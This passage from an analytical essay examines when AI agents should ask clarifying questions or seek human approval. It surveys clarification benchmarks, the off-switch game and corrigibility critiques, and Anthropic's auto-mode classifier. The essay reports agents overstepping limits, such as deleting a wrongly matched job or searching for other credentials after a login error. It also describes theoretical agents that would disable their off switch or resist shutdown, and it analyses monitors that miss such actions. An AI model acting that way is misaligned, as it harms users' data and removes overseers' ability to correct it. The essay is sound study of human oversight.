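The alpaca game suggests the same. The model's estimated value for each of its first questions was more than 0.2. A yes-or-no question can at most double the chance of a correct guess, and without questions the model guessed the right animal only 1% of the time, so the immediate value of the first question was about 0.01 at most. Step 5 probably contributes to this error. Under Bayes' rule, the new beliefs, averaged over the possible answers, equal the old belief, but the model's new estimates may not.

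With accurate values, the agent would have given up before its first question, because the method is myopic. It kept asking because it overestimated the benefit of the next answer. This helped when the penalty for asking was small and hurt when it was large, so the good results in this game may depend partly on the overestimation offsetting the myopia.

### Training a model to ask

The method also needs many calls to the model. Five yes-or-no questions have ten possible replies, and the model must re-estimate its probabilities for each one. Other researchers instead train a model to ask good questions directly.

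*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model that monitors another agent and can question the user after each of the agent's tool calls. The user's true goal is known during training, and the reward for a question is how much the user's reply raises the log-probability that the model gives to a written version of this goal, averaged over its tokens. Asking nothing earns 0. The simulated user gives details only when asked a specific question, because otherwise the model could earn rewards with vague ones.

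The trained model raised the average success rate of five agents from 23.6% to 27.3% on τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. It asked 1.2 questions per task, but the total number of steps rose by only 0.3. An untrained model with almost five times as many parameters asked 2.6 questions and lowered the success rate slightly.

The improvement is small partly because unclear requests weren't the agents' main problem. One agent succeeded on 15.4% of tasks without asking questions and 17.8% when it asked them, but only 18% when the researchers told it everything the user wanted.

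The reward measures information about the goal instead of its value for the decision, and it includes no charge for the user's time.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, which uses separate rewards for what to ask and when to ask. To score a question, a frozen copy of the model calculates the log-probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply in the conversation. The difference is the "counterfactual information gain". The model also gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for answering one without asking or for asking about a clear one. It earns a further reward for the accuracy of its answer.

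The main test was PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial reports, some of them ambiguous, such as a request for an amount that doesn't say which year. Accuracy was measured by F1, which is how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.581 after ordinary training on example conversations, and it never asked for clarification. With CIGAsk it scored 0.795, and it asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones.

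Because only about 16% of the requests in PACIFIC are ambiguous, asking about 26% of the clear ones makes most of the model's questions unnecessary. Out of 1,000 requests, it would ask about 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones. After the same training, another model, Gemma 2 9B, would ask about 130 ambiguous requests and only 26 clear ones, with nearly the same accuracy.

Both rewards were necessary. Without the bonus for recognising ambiguity, the first model asked about only 17% of ambiguous requests. Without the information-gain reward, it still asked about 76%, but its answers after asking were less accurate. Accuracy also fell, to 0.607, when the model being trained scored its own questions instead of the frozen copy doing so.

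In both of these methods, the designer fixes the model's willingness to ask during training. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, state the cost in the prompt instead, so that it can change from one conversation to the next. The model can answer directly, answer several interpretations at once, or ask. Its reward is:

accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words in the answer)

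Accuracy is an F1 score from 0 to 100. With α = 20, a question is worth asking only if it raises the expected score by more than 20 points. For each request and each pair of costs, the researchers simulate many conversations and find which choice does best on average across the possible meanings. They then train the model on the best conversations with that choice. Averaging over meanings prevents the model from learning to copy a lucky guess.

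The table shows how often models asked a question on AmbigQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions that includes many ambiguous ones.

| Model | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 55% | 43% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 34% | 30% | 22% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions as the penalty for asking rose, while the trained model asked fewer. The trained model also adjusted smoothly to penalties it hadn't seen in training. These results are better than those of the file-reading test in the last section. But the trained model was much less reliable on individual requests. When α rose from 0 to 20, it made only 45% of the changes it should have made on AmbigQA, and 62% on PACIFIC.

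The accuracy scores of Berant's model and CIGAsk aren't directly comparable, even on PACIFIC, because Berant and colleagues average over all their cost settings, including those where the model should accept a less accurate answer to avoid bothering the user.

### How often agents ask

*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 210 questions that fit both a famous answer and an obscure one. One describes a team sport with a fast projectile, which sounds like baseball, but the intended answer is Hornussen, a Swiss game played with a puck. The agent could search the web, ask a simulated user yes-or-no questions, or answer.

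The best of the 17 models, GPT-5, got 13.7% right, compared with 67.9% when it had all the missing details. Questions to the user made up 31% of its actions and a smaller share of most other models' actions. When GPT-5 had to ask at least eight questions before answering, its accuracy on a sample of 50 rose to 40%, from at most 20% without that requirement.

Asking more doesn't help if the questions are poor. GPT-4o-mini asked a question in 74% of its actions but got only 7% right. Claude Sonnet 4 improved only from 8% to 18% when it had to ask more. Most of its errors came from choosing the wrong candidate even after asking and searching.

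All these models date from 2024 and 2025, but Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, found similar problems in newer ones. They took 300 coding and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five essential details in each. An agent could recover these details only by asking. The table shows the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, the share of missing details that the agent asked about, and the share of its questions that were relevant.

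| Model and type of task | Solved with all details | Solved when it had to ask | Details asked about | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4, coding | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

The success rates understate how well the agents ask, because missing a single detail fails the task. An agent with an 80% chance of noticing each of four gaps would find all four only 41% of the time. But the models' chance of noticing each gap was well below 80%. Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model, rewarding it for relevant questions that covered the gaps. It got better at asking and solved more tasks, including in the domain it hadn't trained on.

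Agents do much better if their instructions tell them to ask. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) has 100 programming tasks built from real freelance jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The agent first questions a simulated client for as long as it chooses, then writes the software without further contact. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% of the tasks.

The researchers gave two cheaper models the same tasks under three conditions:

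| Model | No questions | Questions first | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

By asking questions, the models recovered between half and two thirds of what they lost by not having the complete requirements. Some of the remaining loss came from misunderstanding, since models sometimes described a requirement wrongly even after the client had explained it in full. The test can't show whether these models would have asked without being told to, and it doesn't penalize them for asking.

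Data from everyday use suggest that agents ask on their own. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people use its agents, including the coding agent Claude Code. According to a summary by the software company Cosmic, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, while users interrupted it in 7.1%. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* adds that Claude asked more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on simple ones. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request.

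These figures are consistent with the benchmarks. They count only the questions Claude asked, not the ones it should have asked. The benchmarks are also designed so that guessing fails, while in ordinary work a sensible guess is often right. An agent that rarely asks may therefore serve most users well and still fail badly on HiL-Bench.

### Who decides what a question costs?

In all these experiments, the researchers either chose the penalty for asking a question themselves or left it out. Dong and colleagues deduct 0.05 per question and award 10 for a correct diagnosis. These values imply that a patient would answer up to 200 questions to get a correct diagnosis. They also deduct the same amount for the tenth question as for the first, though people may lose patience. They acknowledge that this is a simplification.

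Whether asking is worthwhile can depend on the penalty set for each question. In the shopping task with GPT-4.1, an agent that asked roughly three questions scored 0.60 when the penalty was 0.01 per question, compared with 0.54 for an agent that never asked. When the penalty was 0.05, never asking was best.

Benchmark scores can also discourage unnecessary questions. HiL-Bench combines the share of missing details an agent finds and the share of its questions that are relevant into one score, so an agent that finds 80% of the missing details by asking 50 questions scores 14.5%. *ClarEval* (2026), another benchmark for coding agents, penalises redundant questions. However, HiL-Bench gives every missing detail equal weight, whether a wrong guess would waste a minute or a week.

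The user is best placed to set the price, which a model like Berant's could read from a simple setting. Berant and colleagues suggest that an agent could also infer it from the user's feedback, but leave this for future work.

Even a user's own setting may be wrong if several agents share one person's attention. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), each agent can search old records for a missing requirement, do work that doesn't depend on it, or send a question to a shared manager. If the search succeeds, the manager has more time for the other agents. A question can therefore delay the other agents' questions, and the agent asking it can't see that delay from its own conversation. The paper also shows that giving agents more independent work can make them ask sooner and so increase the demand on the manager. One likely reason is that an agent with other work loses less while it waits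 for a reply.

### Do simulated users answer as people do?

Almost all of these results come from tests in which a language model played the user. Deng, Huang and colleagues checked their model by having two people answer 100 of the agents' questions from the same hidden notes. The people's answers mostly matched the model's, with agreement scores of 0.76 and 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. This shows that the model answered from the notes about as well as a person would. But real users don't have notes, and may not have thought about the question before the agent asks it.

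An unreliable simulated user can also spoil training. Li, Wu and Meng replaced their simulated user, GPT-4o, with a model of 3 billion parameters. In a check of eight ambiguous requests, its reply matched the intended meaning only once. In one case it answered "research and development" when the intended meaning was selling and administrative expenses. The model trained with it asked about only 46% of ambiguous requests, down from 87%, presumably because good questions often went unrewarded. A simulated user with 7 billion parameters got all eight right and worked almost as well as GPT-4o.

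Real people also misread questions, change their minds and reply in a hurry. In the flight example, suppose the user gives the wrong date 10% of the time. The agent should still follow the answer, but it can expect only 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 after asking, so the value of the question falls from 0.6 to 0.3. An agent trained with perfectly reliable users would still value the question at 0.6, so it would ask too often.

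### When the true intention isn't on the list

In Dong and colleagues' guessing games, the agent gets a list of possible animals or conditions that always includes the right one, but a real request comes with no such list. For example, a user who asks to fly "next Friday" may need to arrive by Friday morning, and so want a flight on Thursday night.

An agent will tend to ask too little if the possibilities it considers don't include what the user actually wants. Suppose a correct booking is worth 1 and a wrong one −2, and the agent considers only the two Fridays and is 99% sure of the later one. Booking then seems to be worth 0.97, so asking could add at most 0.03. If there is actually a 10% chance that the user wants something else entirely, booking is worth 0.9 × 0.97 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.67, and an open question that reveals the true intention is worth 0.33, about ten times the agent's estimate.

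A closed question can hide the fact that the agent's list lacks the right answer, since a user who has to pick one of two Fridays can't say that both are wrong. The agent could instead reserve some probability for "none of these" and offer that as an answer. It would still have to estimate how much to reserve, and the experiments in *Value of Information* don't show how, because their lists always included the right answer.

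An agent can also find more questions to ask by starting work. When Trinh and colleagues kept Claude Opus 4.6 from looking at the database or the business rules in the database tasks, the share of missing details it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. For instance, a request to count "quick pit stops" may sound clear until the agent finds that the database lists only times and doesn't define "quick". Asking everything at the start saves the user from later interruptions, but the agent should look through whatever it can readily inspect before it decides what to ask.

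## Should the agent itself decide when to consult a person about a risky step?

An agent can choose an action itself and give a person the chance to stop it, instead of asking the user what to do. Suppose a coding agent plans to delete an old database and is 80% sure the user no longer wants the data. If the user doesn't want it, deleting the database saves money and is worth 1 to the user. If the user still wants it, deleting the database is worth −3. Leaving the database alone is worth 0.

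An agent that decides for itself when to ask for approval will ask only when it expects to gain by asking. That works well if its beliefs and goals are right, but people want a veto mainly for cases in which the agent's beliefs or goals are wrong.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice. A robot that aims to maximise a person's utility is considering an action but is unsure of U, the action's utility to that person. It can act straight away, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it continue or switches it off. Acting straight away counts as disabling the off switch, because the person has no chance to intervene.

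Acting is worth E[U], and switching off is worth 0. A rational person who knows U lets the robot continue only if U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. For the database:

- Deleting it without asking is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2.
- Asking first is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

Asking therefore adds 0.6, and the agent should ask if the interruption takes away less than that. The bookkeeping agent valued a perfect check in the same way. The agent learns from the person's decision whether U is positive, which is all it needs to know.

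Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never loses by waiting for a rational person, and note that this parallels the theorem that free information never hurts. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, even if it is almost certain of the sign.

The result depends on the person's response being related to U. Suppose the robot thinks people press off switches at random and it will get to continue with probability q. Waiting is then worth q × E[U], which is never more than the value of the better option between acting and switching off.

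### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the user gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not they still want the data. Asking first is then worth:

0.8 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 3 × e = 0.8 − 1.4e

If e is above about 0.43, this is less than the 0.2 the agent expects from deleting the database without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler can't judge its driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the person isn't fully rational, only an uncertain robot will leave its off switch working.

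The value of asking also depends on which mistakes the person makes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake and approves an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means more mistakes. With β = 1, the user would refuse a useful deletion 27% of the time but approve a harmful one only 5% of the time. Asking would add 0.36, compared with 0.29 if the user had the same overall error rate but was equally likely to err in both cases.

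An agent can also repeat a question to guard against a wrong answer. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), a robot asks a person one or more times which of two goals to pursue, and acts only if all the answers agree. Otherwise it starts a new round of questions. Suppose each answer is wrong 10% of the time and each question reduces the value of the outcome by 1%. The paper's formula then gives a discounted chance of success of 0.891 with one question per round, 0.964 with two and 0.958 with three, so the robot should ask twice per round. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but someone who has misunderstood the question will probably give the same wrong answer again.

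If the agent doesn't know how reliable a person is, it can learn. *Learning to Trust* (2025) tested this on a problem in which a rover looks for valuable rocks and can ask an adviser. When the advice was random, the agent soon noticed and asked an average of only 0.33 times per trial. Asking so rarely is sensible if the agent is right about the adviser, but an agent that wrongly concludes a person is unreliable may stop asking and never discover its mistake.

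### How overconfidence removes the reason to ask

Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the user no longer wants the data, when it should be only 80% sure. It calculates that deleting the database is worth 0.99 − 0.01 × 3 = 0.96 and that asking first is worth 0.99, before any penalty for asking. Asking seems to add only 0.03, so if the penalty is 0.05, the agent deletes the database without asking. At 80%, deleting is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and asking first is worth 0.8, so asking would have added 0.6. By not asking, the agent loses an expected 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55.

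Overconfidence also makes the agent less tolerant of human error. At 80% confidence, a free question is worth asking even if the user is wrong 43% of the time, but at 99% it is worth asking only if the user is wrong less than 3% of the time. This is a realistic problem because language models' stated confidence can be far too high, as the fact-checking experiments showed.

Designers can't solve this problem by making agents as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty gave it a stronger incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

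### Is uncertainty enough?

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates the case for uncertain agents as three principles. The robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out unsure what those preferences are, and it learns about them from human behavior. Such a robot has a reason to accept correction, because a correction is evidence about its objective.

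Critics reply that this reason lasts only as long as the agent is uncertain. Once it has learned everything it can from people, it gains nothing from their veto, a problem the critics call "fully updated deference". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that even a robot that is still uncertain might disable its off switch if it has other sources of information, learn from those sources and then decide whether to act.

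Defenders answer that an agent doesn't need correction if it has learned people's preferences correctly. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether designers can write a procedure that learns the right preferences. Many critics doubt it and want an off switch that still works if the procedure is wrong.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes cases in which programmers' errors in the reward model remove the agent's incentive to obey a shutdown command. For instance, suppose the designer of the database agent forgot to include the harm from lost data. The agent estimates that deleting the database is worth either 1 or 2, depending on how much the user cares about saving money. It would delete the database in either case, so it calculates that letting the user veto the deletion is worth 0. If it also estimates that the user might refuse by mistake, it will prefer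 not to ask, even when asking carries no penalty.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) has a more extreme example, an AI that is going to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI has a reason to ask people which colour they prefer, but not whether they want the paperclips.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) adds that an agent might not value learning, and that even if it does, it might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. Some of the decision rules discussed earlier do lead agents to turn down free information.

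The critics are right about the limits of the theorem. It shows that an agent with well-founded beliefs and roughly the right objective will consult people when that is worthwhile. But the agent uses the same beliefs and objective to calculate the value of consulting, so the errors that make a veto most valuable also make the agent undervalue it.

One response is to stop making deference depend on how valuable the agent estimates deference to be. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five separate utility terms, including one for deference and one for keeping the off switch usable. The terms have a strict ranking, so the agent can't trade deference for a better result on its task. Carey suggests looking for systems that obey shutdown commands as long as one small, verified module works, even if the rest of the reward model is wrong.

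The drawback of this protection is that the agent will also defer to people who are mistaken. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Smitha Milli and colleagues showing that when people aren't perfectly rational, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can do better than one that follows their literal instructions.

### When the agent and the person see different things

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the agent and the person each have information the other lacks. In its main example, a user wants to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the code for deleting the files is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows what running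 the code is worth in each case, and not running it is worth 0.

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks, the user must decide based on the version alone. Running the code has an average payoff of −1 on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, so the user approves only on version 2.0. The average payoff overall is then 1.

The agent and the user do better if the agent runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The user then knows that a request means new code, and still approves only on version 2.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. So an agent may do better by not asking even if the person is rational and both want the same thing.

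If the agent can say which code it has, the user can make the right decision in all four cases. The average payoff rises to 2, and the agent loses nothing by always asking. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer without loss if it can pass on everything it has observed. A request for approval should therefore include everything the agent knows that is relevant to the decision.

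Garber and colleagues show that partial improvements, such as giving the person more information or letting the agent send a slightly longer message, can instead make it best for the agent to ask less often. In a variant of the file example, the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33 when the user knows the full version number rather than only its first digit, but the agent stops asking about one of the two kinds of code. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of how well people and agents work together.

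These results assume that asking is free and that there is only one decision.

### Asking for help when mistakes can't be undone

An agent that learns by trial and error has to make some mistakes, which is unacceptable if a single one could be disastrous. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate this with two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent has no way to tell which is which, but a mentor might know.

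Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor at any step what the mentor would do. The payoff for a step is the probability of getting through it without a catastrophe, and the product of these payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. So if the risk is one in a thousand per step, the chance of getting through 10,000 steps without a catastrophe is less than 0.01%.

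The agent never sees these probabilities. As the run gets longer, it should become almost as safe as the mentor over the whole run, while the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero.

Without further assumptions, no algorithm can both ask rarely and avoid catastrophe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions and makes the right action in each region independent of the right actions in the others. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most regions, and its mistakes eventually make a catastrophe almost certain, even though the mentor would certainly have avoided one.

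Two assumptions make the goal achievable. The first is local generalisation, which means that what the mentor does in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. If the agent copies the mentor's action from situation x′ in situation x, its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant. The other is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. The algorithm then works as follows:

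1. It picks an action with a standard learning method based on the mentor's earlier answers.
2. It finds the most similar situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action.
3. If that situation is too different from the present one, it asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the action.

It also occasionally asks at random so that it keeps learning. The learning method limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how much harm each one can do. This agent asks because the situation is unfamiliar, not because it has calculated what an answer is worth, as the robot in the off-switch game does. Overestimating how good its plan is therefore can't stop it from asking.

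The 2025 paper extends this to tasks in which actions change later situations and the agent must also earn a reward. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's. Over T steps, the number of questions grows at most in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The 2024 bound, T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), grows slightly faster. The table shows what the newer bound implies, ignoring constants.

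| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps before the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 32% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |

A realistic description of a situation would have far more than ten dimensions, so the guarantee would allow the agent to ask almost all the time. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect way to recognise unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. It also starts with no knowledge, and they expect that giving it existing data could considerably reduce the number of questions it asks.

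Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make weaker assumptions about the world, but their agent needs far more computation. It takes its most probable models of the world, enough to cover a set share of its belief, such as 95%, and picks the plan with the best worst case among them. To decide whether to hand over to a mentor, it draws one model of the world and one of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It hands over if the mentor's value in that world would exceed the chosen plan's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of 0.

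The agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over to the mentor falls to zero, though Cohen and Hutter can't say how quickly. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause a given event for the first time. One of the worlds the agent considers is exactly like the real one until the event happens, and gives no reward afterwards. Nothing the agent sees before the event can rule this world out. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep this world in the set, causing the event has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or asks for help.

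Designers therefore don't have to describe the disasters they fear, although the agent will be just as wary of new events that would be good. Worst-case planning discouraged measuring in an earlier example, but here it leads the agent to ask the mentor questions. This is because the agent compares its pessimistic plan with a less pessimistic estimate of what the mentor could achieve. The guarantee holds only if one of the agent's models correctly describes the real world, and the calculation is feasible only for very simple sets of models.

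In all of this work, the mentor chooses the action. Approving someone else's action can be harder. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who would never cause a disaster may still fail to recognise a series of actions that leads to one.

### Approval rules and approval fatigue

A designer can also require approval for certain kinds of action, however confident the agent is. Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

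Incidents in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* show why such a rule is useful. A user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. Another agent hit a login error and searched for other credentials instead of asking permission. Anthropic calls this behavior overeager, because the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user would approve.

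However, people approve almost all permission requests. Anthropic reports that users accepted 93% of them, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. By June 2026, 62% of users had also avoided requests by turning off permission checks at some point or telling Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command.

Most commands are safe and even a perfect reviewer would approve them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

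The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason than real users to be careful. But the decline within a session suggests that frequent requests wear people out. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do pay attention to some requests. A plan probably gives them more to judge than a single command does.

This matters for the value of asking. Suppose the database's owner approves every useful deletion and catches a share k of the harmful ones. Asking then adds 0.2 × 3 × k = 0.6k:

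| Harmful deletions caught | Value of asking |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 |
| 17% | 0.10 |
| 13.6% | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.03 |

A question with a penalty of 0.05 is worth asking early in the session but not after 50 requests. The penalty for an unnecessary request therefore includes the harm from dangerous commands that people miss later because they have stopped reading the requests.

A person can even catch more dangerous commands by reviewing fewer commands. Suppose a session has 100 commands, and the one dangerous command is equally likely to be in either half. If a person reviews them all and catches 17% of dangerous commands in the first half and 5% in the second, the chance of catching the dangerous one is 11%. If the person reviews only the 20 riskiest commands, these include the dangerous one 90% of the time, and the catch rate stays at 17%, the chance is 15%.

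### Letting a separate program decide

Anthropic's auto mode takes most of these decisions away from both the agent and the user. Anthropic lets the agent read files and edit those within the project without approval, partly because users can review and undo the edits. A separate AI model, the classifier, checks most other actions against more than twenty rules, such as those against mass deletion and sending data outside the company. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it that a dangerous action is fine. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a person has to step in.

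In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real overeager ones. With so few overeager actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Only the user can settle such doubts, so a classifier can't fully replace asking them.

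The classifier did much better than the paid testers on the commands they saw, blocking 89%. Anthropic also looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose the mode themselves and may have used manual approval for riskier work. All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product.

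### Which decisions to take away from the agent

Whether the agent or a fixed rule should decide when to ask depends on how often the agent is overconfident and how carefully people read its requests. Suppose the database agent is always 99% sure that a deletion is safe. This confidence is correct except in a share x of cases, where the agent should be only 80% sure. Asking lowers the payoff by 0.05, so the agent never asks. If the reviewer is perfect, a rule that makes the agent ask every time gains 0.55 on average in the overconfident cases and loses 0.02 on average in the others, so the rule is worthwhile if x is above 3.5%.

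With a reviewer who approves every safe deletion but catches only 13.6% of harmful ones, the rule is worthwhile only if x is above 59%. But if a harmful deletion lost 50 instead of 3, the rule would be worthwhile with this reviewer even if the agent's confidence were always correct. This favours requiring approval only for a short list of actions that could do severe or permanent harm. The agent can still ask about other actions when it sees a reason to, but it shouldn't be able to skip approval for those on the list.

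For less serious actions, designers can base the rule on how often the agent has been right. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) studies robots that have failed at a task and can attempt a repair or ask a person one question first. The robot should ask if its diagnosis has a probability of being right that is below a threshold. This threshold falls from 0.82 to 0.59 to 0.24 as the penalty for asking rises from 1 to 3 to 6, and at a penalty of 10 the robot should never ask.

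The paper's reference policy uses the robot's measured accuracy for each type of failure and ignores its confidence in the individual case. Using that confidence can improve on this policy only if the robot is less confident when it is wrong. A designer can check this on test cases before leaving the decision to the robot.

People already make similar distinctions. Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all of his own code but goes back to approving each step when the work affects other teams.
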